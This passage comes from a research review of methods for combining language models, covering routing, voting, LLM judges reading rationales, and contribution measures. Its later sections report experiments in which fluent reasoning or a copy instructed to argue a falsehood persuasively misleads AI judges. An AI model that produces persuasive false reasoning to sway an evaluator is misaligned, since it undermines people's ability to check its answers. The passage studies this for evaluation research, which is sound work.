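In *MoCo*, Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) present a software library with 26 ways of combining models, including routing, exchanging text and merging weights. They ran the methods on two pools of three models each and compared the results with the best single model in each pool. One pool contained general models from different developers, and the other contained models fine-tuned on different parts of a public training collection. The fine-tuned models are named after sets of general instructions and conversations, so they were probably less specialised than a model trained for medicine or law.

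Across both pools and six kinds of task, combining models beat the best single model in 61.0% of cases. None of the 26 methods is exactly a zero-shot judge reading one round of answers and rationales, and the closest methods gave very different results with the same fine-tuned models. LLM-Blender, which can use trained parts, scored 0.859 in mathematics, against the best member's 0.774, and 0.657 in general question answering, against 0.588. In safety it scored 0.558, below the best member's 0.586. In Multiagent Feedback, the models criticise and revise one another's answers before a language model summarises the result. This method scored below the best member in both mathematics (0.696) and question answering (0.496). Majority voting beat the best member in question answering but scored only 0.608 in mathematics.

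Feng and colleagues also looked at questions that none of the three fine-tuned models had answered correctly alone. On average, the combined systems solved 18.5% of them, an effect the *MoCo* paper calls collaborative emergence. This estimates g in the earlier formula, the success rate when every collaborator is wrong, but it averages over many methods, including some that train the models or merge their weights. If every member fails on the same 20% of the questions, a g of 18.5% adds 3.7 percentage points to the system's overall accuracy.

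This does not necessarily mean that the systems gained a new ability. By default, the models in *MoCo* choose their words partly at random, so a model that fails a question once may solve it on another attempt. *MoCo* does not compare the 18.5% with the result of asking the same models again. Guessing could also explain some of the successes. On general question answering, where the main tests are multiple choice, the average rate was 15.8%, and a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time. The 17.6% on coding problems is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass its tests by luck, although repeated attempts could still account for some of it.

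*MoCo* also provides evidence that variety helps. With eight participants throughout, results improved as the pool went from one model repeated eight times to eight different models. This can be reconciled with Li and colleagues' finding if the repeated model was not the strongest of the eight, since adding different models could then raise both quality and diversity.

### How much one member contributes

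A system's overall score doesn't show which members it needs. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, measured this by removing one model at a time. If v(N) is the score of the system with the full pool N, and v(N∖{i}) is its score without model i, the leave-one-out contribution of model i is

v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

A positive number means the system does worse without the model, zero means the model is redundant, and a negative number means the system does better without it. Testing every model in a pool of n takes n + 1 runs of the system, one with the full pool and one with each model removed.

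Leave-one-out is a substitute for a more thorough measure, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of model i is the average change in the score when model i joins the pool, taken over every order in which the models can be added. Calculating it requires a score for every subset of the pool, which means 256 subsets for only eight models.

An invented example shows how leave-one-out contributions and Shapley values can differ. Suppose models A and B are identical and each scores 80% alone, while C scores 60% but correctly answers some questions that they get wrong. All three together score 85%, and C paired with either A or B also scores 85%. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so each has a leave-one-out contribution of zero. Removing C lowers the score by 5 points, so the weakest model is the only one this measure counts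 as useful. The Shapley value, counting an empty pool as zero, gives A and B about 31 points each and C about 23, because it averages each model's contribution over every order of adding the models, including those in which A or B comes first.

Feng and colleagues applied leave-one-out to five pools, twelve methods and twelve datasets. One pool consisted of four fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each, specialised in following instructions, mathematics, coding and long texts. The others contained general models of various sizes and models from academic projects. The methods included routing, several kinds of text exchange and some that train the participating models, but no plain zero-shot judge of independent answers. Combining models improved scores by an average of 11.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.7 to 14.7. Because that average covers such different methods,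 it doesn't show how much a judge would improve on the best specialist. Gains were most consistent on coding and smallest on general question answering, where four of the five pools benefited least.

The main finding is that a model's score alone had little or no detectable correlation with its contribution. Across 15 combinations of pool and method type, Feng and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation in 12, and a correlation of at most 0.29 in the other three. They then trained a model to contribute more, which a later section covers.

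This means the model with the best benchmark score is not necessarily the most useful one for a developer to add to a pool. That agrees with the theory, since a strong model adds little if it repeats what the others know. However, solo accuracy may still matter, for two reasons.

The leave-one-out measure understates the contribution of strong but redundant models, as the example with A and B shows. A Shapley value includes the model's solo performance as a term, so it would be tied more closely to the solo score, though Feng and colleagues report that leave-one-out correlated with exact Shapley values in a check. The other reason is that each data point in their analysis was one model on one dataset with one method, so solo scores varied both because some models were better and because some datasets were easier. A developer choosing models for one task needs to know whether the better model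 on that task contributes more, and pooling the datasets can hide this.

The leave-one-out result is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that average accuracy matters a lot. They compared pools of stronger or weaker answers, while leave-one-out removes a single model from a pool. A pool of strong models can do well even if removing any one of them would make little difference.

### When one model or a vote does better

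A system of several models usually does more computing than one model, and that alone can improve its answers. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking tokens, the words and word pieces a model writes while reasoning before it answers. They tested four general models, not fine-tuned for the task, on questions that require several linked facts. In one of their five multi-agent designs, which was close to a zero-shot judge, several copies of a model answered independently and a judge picked the best candidate.

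With 1,000 thinking tokens in total, a single model averaged 41.8% across the models and tests, while the design with a judge averaged 33.3%. At 10,000 tokens, the averages were 42.6% and 42.0%. Sharing a small budget leaves each copy too few tokens to reason well, so the judge has worse answers to choose from, but a large budget mostly removes this problem. On one of the tests, the judge design with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the single model at 10,000 tokens, 71.9% to 69.2%, although the difference was within the margin of error. Other designs did better than a single model at 100 tokens, where none of the models could reason much.

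Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let C be everything a single model has in its context, Y the correct answer, and M the messages that several agents write on the basis of C. Since M comes from C, it cannot contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

An ideal reader of C can do at least as well as an ideal reader of M, because it can produce the same kind of messages and then choose an answer by the same method.

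Real models do not make perfect use of their context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a chain of agents that passed on partial results beat the single model. The argument has a more basic problem with fine-tuned specialists, whose replies draw on knowledge that training stored in their weights. If the single model's context lacks that knowledge, the inequality doesn't apply, because the messages contain information from another source. The experiment used copies of one model, so it can't show how much such knowledge helps, but it shows that gains from extra computation can be mistaken for gains from collaboration.

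The best single model was also hard to beat in forecasting. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had general models compare 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, two at a time, and predict which of each pair would raise more money. Fundraising was still in progress. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final amounts, meaning it put about 79% of pairs in the right order. Combining the top three models, or all 20, gave a lower correlation. The exception was a pair of strong models that reached 0.77 together, but this gain was too small to be statistically significant.

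These combinations used votes and averages, without a judge or rationales, so they give little evidence about whether a judge could have done better. They do show how weaker members can make an average worse. The comparison also favors the single model, because nobody knew which one was best until the projects had finished. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 other projects, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only about 0.54 with the first, so someone who had to pick a forecaster in advance might not have picked the best one.

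*Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) tested a judge that reads reasons on medical literature reviews. Three inexpensive general models assessed whether papers met the criteria for inclusion in a review, each giving an answer and its reasoning for every criterion. A more powerful general model then read all of these and gave its own answer. None of the models was trained for the task. In another version, the judge graded each model's answer, and the program used the grades to weight the answers. The test covered 28 reviews and more than 66,000 papers.

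Combining models worked better than using any one of them, and voting was the best way to combine them. The version with grades came second, and the version in which the judge gave its own answer did worse. Both cost much more than voting. On the larger group of reviews, voting had a mean average precision of 0.462, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a higher score means relevant papers are nearer the top of the list.

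In this vote, a small language model scored how positive each answer and its rationale were, and the program averaged the three scores. Voting therefore used the text of the rationales, if crudely, rather than only counting answers. The task may also have favoured voting, since an average of three scores gives a finer ranking than one model's verdict. This advantage would not exist for questions with a single correct answer. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that a stronger model reading all the rationales will beat a simple rule.

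### Deferring to a weaker specialist

In most of these experiments, the specialist knew, or may have known, more than the judge. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) included a task where the specialist knew less. They gave an agent (a general model that can run programs and act over many steps) access to several specialist models and 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions. The astronomy specialist, AstroSage-8B, answered 67.1% correctly, while the agent's general model scored 96.7% when it answered the questions itself.

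The agents would have done best by ignoring the specialist, but they used it in 99.8% of runs, even when nothing in the instructions pointed to it, and averaged 68.5%. The same happened on a set of medical questions, where every run used a weaker medical model and adopted its answers. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents may assume a specialist is better than a general model, or may never try answering the questions themselves.

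An agent that decides to run one specialist differs from a judge that reads several answers and rationales. The task description and the available tools may have encouraged the agents to use a model, whereas a warning in the judge's prompt and the removal of the collaborators' names might reduce undue deference. But the result shows that comparisons are incomplete if they count only the collaborators as members. The judge can answer questions too, and if it is better than all the collaborators, the system has to beat the judge working alone. For example, a system that combines three specialists scoring 67% with a judge scoring 97% could reach 80%, which is 13 points above its best collaborator but 17 points below the judge alone.

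### What changes along with the judge

Comparing a whole system with one model changes several things at once. The system has more answers to work with and usually uses more computing time. Its members may have different knowledge, and in some designs they revise their answers after reading one another's. The judge adds its own knowledge as well as its skill at choosing.

Suppose a system scores 76% and its best specialist 70%. If the judge also scores 76% without seeing the specialists' answers and rationales, the specialists have added nothing. If it scores 76% after reading three answers from the best specialist, the other specialists were unnecessary. If a majority vote over the original answers also gives 76%, the judge did not need to read the rationales. DuetRAG's result with ChatGPT does not rule out the first explanation, that the judge could have done as well alone. Li and colleagues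 tested the second, sampling the best specialist repeatedly, and found that it accounted for most of the benefit of their mixtures.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. In Tran and Kiela's test with a small budget, the copies had less room to reason, so their answers may have been worse before the judge read them. The system's low score is therefore not evidence that the judge chose badly. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many answers the judge corrected and how many it spoiled. A system that gains 6 points may have corrected 6% of the answers and spoiled none, or corrected 16% and spoiled 10%. The second system would be much riskier to use.

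A fair test of value for money would give the single model the system's whole budget, including the cost of the judge's prompt. A limit on thinking tokens, such as the one Tran and Kiela used, does not count the text that the judge has to read.

To measure the judge's choices separately, an experimenter has to save the collaborators' answers and rationales and give the same ones to every selection method.

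## Selection rules tested on the same stored answers

Researchers can compare selection rules, such as a vote or a judge's ranking, by applying each one to the same stored answers. Because the answers don't change, any difference in accuracy comes from the selection rule.

Ji and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind. The candidate answers came from general models, not fine-tuned specialists, and each pool contained repeated attempts by a single model. The judge was zero-shot and read the rationales.

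### Losing a correct answer

Before replaying any stored answers, Ji and colleagues measured how often a group of models reports a wrong answer when at least one member gave a correct one. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, on 2,450 medical questions three times under each of four procedures. A single copy was right on 39.88% of the questions, and a majority vote of five copies was right on 41.06%.

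In the third procedure, a committee of five copies answered, read one another's answers and evidence, and answered again, and then a judge read both rounds. This procedure scored 42.20% and used almost eleven times as many tokens as a single answer. In the fourth, a program pooled the evidence from five independent responses without showing which answer each piece supported, and a judge decided from the pooled evidence. That procedure scored 41.89%.

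Coverage was 13 to 14 points higher than accuracy in the three procedures with several answers. When a correct answer was outnumbered, the committee reported the popular error in 73.25% of cases, compared with 59.61% for the procedure with pooled evidence. The latter may have done better because its judge could not see how many copies supported each answer, or because its copies could not talk one another out of a correct answer. The two procedures differ in too many ways to tell these explanations apart.

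### Ranking the stored candidates

Ji and colleagues tested selection rules on the same stored answers to 16,278 multiple-choice questions from five tests. About three quarters of the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted each question at least 16 times, and the researchers drew five pools of eight candidate answers per question from these attempts, 81,390 pools in all.

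The same model then acted as judge and ranked the eight candidates in each pool from best to worst. Its prompt contained the question, the answer options and the eight rationales in shuffled order, without names. Unlike the example prompt in the first section, it did not list the candidates' answers, although a rationale can make its answer obvious.

A candidate drawn at random was right 42.53% of the time. The majority vote scored 63.82%, and the judge's first choice scored 69.04%. When the researchers replaced the judge's order with a random one, accuracy fell to 42.47%, so the improvement came from the ranking.

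### Combining the ranking with the vote

Reporting the judge's first choice ignores how many candidates agree, and voting ignores the judge. Ji and colleagues combined the two by giving higher-ranked candidates more votes. In a pool of k candidates, the candidate at rank i has weight

wᵢ = (k − i)ᵗ,

where i is 0 for the top candidate, 1 for the next, and so on. A program adds up the weights behind each answer and reports the answer with the highest total. The number t sets the judge's influence. At t = 0 every candidate has a weight of 1, which is a majority vote.

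Suppose six models answer the dosage question from the first section, whose correct answer is 1,200 mg. The judge's top-ranked answer is 900 mg, from a model that counted three doses a day instead of four. The next two answers are 1,200 mg, and the last three are 300 mg. With t = 2, the weights from top to bottom are 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, so 1,200 mg wins with 25 + 16 = 41.

| t | Total for 300 mg | Total for 900 mg | Total for 1,200 mg | Reported answer |
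|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 300 mg |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 1,200 mg |
| 2 | 14 | 36 | 41 | 1,200 mg |
| 3 | 36 | 216 | 189 | 900 mg |

The vote and the judge's first choice are both wrong here, but combining them gives the correct answer because it has some support and ranks fairly high. If t is too high, the top candidate outweighs all the others combined. In a pool of eight, this happens at t = 5, where the top weight is 32,768 and the other seven add up to 29,008.

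On the stored pools, accuracy was between 70.82% and 70.95% for t = 2, 3 and 4, about 7 points better than the vote and almost 2 points better than the judge's first choice. The researchers picked this range after seeing the results, but the choice of t within it hardly affects overall accuracy. The best t differed between tests and between models, so a developer would need some labelled questions to set it.

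The rule is less useful for a system with only three collaborators. If two agree and the judge ranks the other one first, the weights are 3ᵗ for the lone candidate and 2ᵗ + 1 for the pair. The pair always wins if t is below 1, and the lone candidate always wins if t is above 1. No setting of t weighs the evidence differently from one pool to the next.

### When the judge's first choice helps

Ji and colleagues also grouped the questions by availability, the share of a question's stored attempts that were correct. The table leaves out 363 questions whose attempts were all right or all wrong.

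| Availability | Questions | Judge's first choice compared with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | 2,407 | +6.02 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | 10,269 | +7.87 points |
| Above 62.5% | about 3,200 | −3.22 points |

When most attempts are correct, the vote is already reliable, and a judge that departs from it will make more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The judge does better overall partly because so many questions fell in the middle group. If all questions were in the upper two groups, and the gains and losses within each group stayed the same, the judge's first choice would match the vote when about 71% of questions were in the top group and do worse above that. Good specialists answering routine questions in their own field could easily have a larger share of questions in the top group.

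The gain in the bottom group is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. On questions with very low availability, the judge placed a correct candidate above a wrong one less than half the time, which is worse than chance. It could still beat the vote, because the vote is rarely right when so few candidates are correct. For example, if one of eight candidates is correct and the other seven agree on a wrong answer, the vote always fails, while a random pick succeeds 12.5% of the time.

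Small pools provide better evidence. In pools of six with exactly one correct candidate, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 40.1 percentage points, so it must have been right at least 40.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a random pick. This judge could often recognise a correct answer that no other candidate gave.

### Difficulty and availability

The judge's ranking improved quickly as availability rose. Ji and colleagues measured ranking quality as the probability that a random correct candidate ranks above a random wrong one from the same pool, where 0.5 is chance. The curve they fitted to this probability reached half of its total rise above chance at an availability of 14.7%.

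One explanation is that a judge does better when its prompt contains more correct candidates, which could support one another. Another is that few correct candidates are available when a question is hard, and hard questions are also harder to judge. In ordinary pools, both explanations predict the same pattern, because hard questions produce few correct candidates.

To separate them, the researchers built pools with exactly two correct and six wrong candidates for 12,184 questions. The ranking still improved with availability, and the midpoint of the rise was 12.2%, so the number of correct candidates in the prompt can't explain the pattern. When the model rarely finds the right answer to a question, its correct and incorrect rationales also seem harder to tell apart. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses with poor explanations.

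The control does not show whether the judge lacks the knowledge to assess these rationales or the rationales are poor. A different general model, Mimo v2.5, showed a similar pattern when it ranked DeepSeek's candidates, so the pattern isn't limited to models judging their own work. But when Mimo wrote the candidates with its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek ranked them about equally well at every level of availability. With the reasoning mode on, ranking quality again rose steeply with availability, although its average was the same.

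The judge's accuracy also depended on the kind of question. In the pools with two correct and six wrong candidates, DeepSeek ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one 85.8% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 55.7% of the time on MuSR, which has puzzles based on long stories such as murder mysteries. A developer can't assume that a judge tested on one kind of question will be as good on another.

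### Adding more candidates

The judge's advantage over voting shrank as the pool grew. With two candidates, its first choice beat the vote by 13.52 points. Two candidates either agree or tie, so voting between them is no better than picking one at random, and the whole gain came from the judge's choices when the candidates disagreed. With fourteen candidates the judge led by 0.75 points, and with sixteen it trailed by 0.34 points, but neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

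In a larger pool, a correct answer that the model produces fairly often is more likely to outnumber each of the scattered wrong answers. Voting therefore improves, and the judge has fewer mistakes to correct but more text to read. Ji and colleagues estimate that judging cost at most $0.39 per 1,000 additional correct answers in pools of up to six, but $6.28 in pools of fourteen.

Voting does not always catch up with the judge. In pools of sixteen answers written by Mimo without its reasoning mode, the vote scored 20.28% and DeepSeek's first choice scored 57.73%. With the reasoning mode on, the scores on the same questions were 61.83% and 64.79%. Part of the 37-point gain without reasoning mode may come from DeepSeek's own knowledge, as with ChatGPT in DuetRAG.

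### Corrections and losses

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models each gave 16 responses to the same 150 questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time (the coverage). When the majority vote was wrong, a correct response was present only 43% of the time, so even a perfect selector could not have corrected the other 57% of wrong votes.

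The room for improvement can be much smaller. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) describes 594 pools of five answers to graduate-level science questions, all from one general model. In 87.5% of the pools, all five answers were the same. The first answer was right in 283 pools, and a perfect selector would have been right in only 18 more, a gain of 3 percentage points.

One language model acting as selector corrected 5 of those 18 wrong answers but replaced 15 of the 283 correct ones with wrong ones, so it finished 10 answers behind a rule that always takes the first response. It spoiled only 5.3% of the correct answers, but there were almost sixteen times as many correct answers as wrong ones. With 5 corrections, it would have beaten the rule only if it had spoiled fewer than 1.8% of the correct answers.

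When different models disagree, there are more correct answers to recover. In *Minority Sentinel*, He (2026) had three different models debate questions from six tests. When they disagreed, the minority was right in about a quarter of cases, and recovering all of these answers would have raised accuracy by about 10 points. But a language-model judge changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. It recovered more correct minority answers than He's trained classifier, but the classifier overrode the majority less readily and was more accurate overall.

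*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a small test that, unlike most of these replays, used candidates from a model with further training. The model gave four answers to each of 30 general-knowledge questions. A judge that scored each candidate got 3 right, the majority vote got 6 and the first answer got 4. When the same judge could overrule the default only if its choice passed an evidence check, the system got 8 right. With so few questions, the difference between 6 and 8 could easily be chance. The test also did not combine specialists, since all the candidates came from one model.

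### Comparing rationales where they diverge

A judge that reads several complete rationales has to find the important disagreement itself. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tried using a program to find it. Their system, AgentAuditor, splits each rationale into short steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, producing a tree in which shared reasoning forms the trunk and each disagreement starts a new branch.

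At each fork, the judge reads the shared steps before it and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the branch with the better reasoning, checking for problems such as arithmetic errors and unsupported assumptions, then moves on to the next fork. In one example, three models work out how many pizzas to buy for a group of friends. They use the same plan, but one adds slices from pizzas cut into 12 to slices from pizzas cut into 8, and another counts an extra person. Each mistake appears at a fork where another branch doesn't make it.

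Yang and colleagues tested two versions of the judge, one trained to resist popular errors and one zero-shot. They compared both with a majority vote and an ordinary zero-shot judge that read the complete rationales. Every method used the same three candidates, which came from general models. MuSiQue questions require several linked facts, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions.

| Method | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
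|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.79% | 59.87% |
| Judge reads complete rationales | 30.45% | 58.53% |
| Zero-shot judge compares branches | 32.31% | 60.93% |
| Trained judge compares branches | 34.17% | 63.37% |

The ordinary judge barely differed from the vote on MuSiQue and did worse on TriviaQA. The zero-shot judge with the tree beat the vote on both. Yang and colleagues attribute this to comparing the evidence better, but their other figures suggest that the zero-shot version did better mainly by intervening less.

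On the 3,000 TriviaQA questions, the vote chose a wrong answer 287 times when a correct one was available. The reported rates imply that the ordinary judge corrected about 152 of these errors but replaced about 192 correct answers with wrong ones. The zero-shot judge with the tree corrected about 105 errors and introduced about 73. When it overruled the vote, its new answer was right 28.4% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary judge's 29.8%.

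The tree may not be the only reason for this restraint. In AgentAuditor, the judge sees how many models support each branch, although it is prompted to decide by the quality of the reasoning. AgentAuditor can also fall back on the majority answer when the comparison is inconclusive. Giving the ordinary judge the same fallback would show how much the tree itself contributes.

Another of their tests shows how strongly an ordinary judge can follow the majority. On school math problems where the correct answer was outnumbered, the judge recovered only 6.7% of the correct answers, while a model that solved the problems again from scratch got 34.65% right. On competition problems the judge did better, with 72.73% against 3.64% for the model starting from scratch. Reading other models' work seems most useful when the judge would struggle to solve the problem itself.

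In 83.1% of the wrong votes on MuSiQue and 76.2% of those on TriviaQA, none of the three candidate answers was correct, so no selector could have fixed those errors.

### Reading the evidence behind an answer

Candidates can be much longer than a rationale. An agent that searches the web may take dozens of steps before it answers, and its log contains web pages as well as its reasoning. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran a general model eight times on each task and compared ways of combining the runs. In their own method, AggAgent, a zero-shot judge starts with the final answers, searches the logs for keywords and reads a few steps at a time. It then writes its own answer.

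The table shows results for GLM-4.7-Flash, which both did the tasks and judged the answers. BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find on the web, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level academic questions.

| Method | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 27.42% | 25.00% |
| Majority vote | 32.67% | 26.45% |
| Answer with the highest stated confidence | 51.33% | 30.97% |
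| Judge reads final answers and explanations | 53.33% | 32.90% |
| Judge also searches the logs | 56.00% | 37.42% |
| Coverage | 58.67% | 50.97% |

The judge that reads only final answers and explanations is the closest match to the method in this report, except that it doesn't choose among fine-tuned specialists. On BrowseComp, it did far better than voting, but so did a simple rule that takes the most confident answer. The test used only 150 BrowseComp questions, and the judge and the confidence rule differed by three.

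Searching the logs helped on both tests. The judge is instructed to trust search results over the agent's conclusions from them. When Lee and colleagues hid the agents' private reasoning but left the search results, the average score across six tests fell by at most 2.8 points, and it hardly changed for the strongest model. The judge was mostly using evidence from outside the models. A specialist that answers from memory provides no such evidence, so its rationale gives a judge less to check.

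For a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, the researchers examined 19 questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which at least one run was right but the judge's final answer was wrong. In 13 of them, the judge had found the right information and then misread or ignored it.

This judge can also be right when every candidate is wrong. With MiniMax-M2.5 judging the weaker model's runs on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, AggAgent answered 109 of 150 questions correctly (72.67%). Coverage was 108 questions (72.00%), so AggAgent correctly answered at least one question that every run got wrong. Lee and colleagues say this can happen when each run finds part of the evidence but draws a wrong conclusion, and the judge puts the parts together.

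A version of AggAgent that had to select one run's answer unchanged was competitive on some of the search tasks. It did much worse on long research reports, where different runs may cover different topics better. Whether to select or synthesize therefore depends partly on whether an answer can be good in some places and bad in others.

The judge's ability also matters. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, gave a judge the complete logs of three teams of agents built on general models. With GPT-4o in every role, the judge did at least as well as a majority vote but did not reach coverage. When a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, did the tasks and judged its own logs, the system did no better than a single team. Replacing only the judge with GPT-4o improved the result substantially. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's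 long reasoning confused it when it read that reasoning back.

### What a replay leaves open

The judge comes last and can't change the pool of answers, so replaying stored answers tests the final step realistically. The main uncertainty is whether the stored pools resemble those that a group of specialist models would produce.

To build the candidate pools for their main experiment, Ji and colleagues named one answer option in each prompt and told the model to consider it, but left it free to choose another. When a question had too few correct or wrong candidates, they made extra attempts, up to 128 on some questions. This gave the judge varied candidates to rank, but it probably produced more disagreement than the model would show in normal use. Voting beat a random candidate by 21 points in these pools, but beat a single answer by about one point in the medical runs.

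Agreement among repeated attempts by one model also differs from agreement among specialists. A model that gives the same answer six times out of eight probably favours it strongly, but when two specialists out of three agree, the third may be the only one trained in the relevant field. A rule that adds up support could then count against the best-informed specialist, and rank-weighted voting might lose the advantage it had here. Testing the rules on stored answers from real specialists would settle this, but none of these experiments did so.

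Stored answers don't show whether the judge relied on the candidates or on its own knowledge, so researchers still have to test it without the candidates. Scoring also checks only the final answer, so a judge gains credit for accepting a correct guess with a faulty rationale and loses credit for rejecting it. To find out how rationales affect the judge's choice, researchers have to change the rationales while keeping the answers fixed.

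## Experiments that change the rationales

To see how a judge's verdicts change, researchers have removed rationales, attached them to other answers, and had models write more persuasive ones.

### Removing and swapping rationales

Ji and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rank 713 pools of eight candidates zero-shot under five conditions. Wrong candidates outnumbered correct ones in every pool. General models without fine-tuning wrote the candidates, answering questions from Humanity's Last Exam and a test of graduate-level science. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

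| What the judge saw | Ranking quality |
|---|---|
| Answers with their own rationales | 0.684 |
| Answers only | 0.654 |
| Rationales only | 0.655 |
| Answers moved to other candidates | 0.568 |
| Rationales moved to other candidates | 0.482 |

Adding rationales to the answers improved the ranking by only 0.03, which means the judge ordered about three more pairs in every hundred correctly. It did nearly as well without them, presumably because it could use some prior knowledge about the questions. It also did nearly as well with rationales alone, but rationales often reveal the answers.

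Moving the rationales to other candidates removed the judge's advantage over chance. Ji and colleagues conclude that the ranking relies on the match between a rationale and its conclusion. That may be true, but a judge that never checked the match would score almost the same, because each candidate was still counted as correct or wrong by its original answer. Suppose a judge looks only at rationales and its ranking normally scores 0.655, where chance is 0.5. After the move, a correct candidate can have any rationale except its own, so it is slightly less likely than a wrong candidate to have one written for a correct answer. In a pool of eight, this judge's expected score is 0.5 − 0.155/7, or about 0.478.

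The results are better evidence about which text influenced the ranking more. The ranking still partly followed the rationales when the answers moved, but it no longer followed the answers when the rationales moved. The judge may therefore rank a correct answer low because its rationale is poor, as could happen to the 1,200 mg in the dosage example when its only support was "300 × 4".

On the questions the models most often got wrong, moving the text made no statistically clear difference. This is consistent with the larger experiment, where the judge ranked less well on such questions.

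### One answer and its reasoning

Long reasoning can change a judge's verdict much more than these short rationales did. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* compares verdicts on one answer at a time, with and without the reasoning that the answering model generated first. Ten zero-shot judges gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own. The answers came from general models not fine-tuned for the task.

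The table covers 500 factual questions for each model that wrote answers. Its percentages are calculated from the study's totals. Each cell gives the figure without the reasoning first, then the figure with it.

| Answers from | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |
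| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% |

Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted nearly every answer once it saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest judges in the study, used the small model's reasoning to catch most of that model's wrong answers. Sonnet's overall agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

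However, Claude also rejected 44% of the correct answers after reading the reasoning. Its accuracy still improved because only 23.2% of Qwen's answers were correct. At the same acceptance rates, reading the reasoning would have made Claude less accurate if more than about 38% of the answers had been correct, and a developer would expect specialists to exceed that in their own field.

Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, the stronger model, misled every judge that read it. Claude's agreement with the answer key fell from 90.0% to 55.8%, and GPT-4o's fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. The researchers suggest that the reasoning looked plausible and well structured even when the answer was wrong.

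One of Qwen's wrong answers shows how this can happen. Asked who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns", Qwen first places the song on the wrong album, then describes a fan with a connection to the band and concludes that the girl is Amanda Kessel. The reference answer is Lisa Stelly. Each step follows smoothly from the one before, so a judge that lacks the correct answer has little basis for rejecting the name.

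To test how much fluency matters, the researchers put four true but irrelevant statements, such as the freezing point of water, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. Replacing the true statements with false ones lowered Qwen3-8B's rate further, to 47.6%, but raised GPT-4o's slightly, to 23.4%. The true statements had much less effect when placed at the end. None of these statements affected the argument for the answer, so the judges' decisions depended at least partly on how the text read.

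An easy test can hide this weakness. On school math problems, where 94% of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B's agreement with the answer key rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, because it accepted 99% of the answers. On harder problems with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%.

Before seeing the reasoning behind DeepSeek's answers, GPT-4o accepted 94% of the correct ones and 17% of the wrong ones. Afterwards it accepted 97% and 87%, so its verdicts became a much weaker guide to which answers were right. A judge that compares several candidates would choose as before if reasoning made them all look equally better, but here it seems to have helped the wrong answers more. A judge that had to rank the candidates might still distinguish some of the right answers from the wrong ones.

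### A persuasive case for a falsehood

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had two copies of a model give competing answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One copy had to explain the correct answer without trying to persuade, while the other had to defend a wrong answer forcefully and admit no doubt. For example, when asked whether sharks can get cancer, the persuasive copy replied "Absolutely not" and credited the sharks' unique immune system.

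A third copy, working zero-shot, read both explanations in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Agarwal and Khanna tested five general models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them, and set word limits from 30 to 300.

Their basic measure is the persuasion override rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. They also weight each question by the judge's confidence:

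weighted override rate = (total confidence on overridden questions) / (total confidence on all questions).

The confidence figure combines the judge's own rating with the probability that the model assigns to its choice. Suppose a judge picks the falsehood on two questions out of ten, with a confidence of 0.9 on those two and 0.6 on the rest. The basic rate is 20%, but the confidence-weighted rate is 1.8/6.6, or 27%, because the judge's confidence is higher on the two wrong answers.

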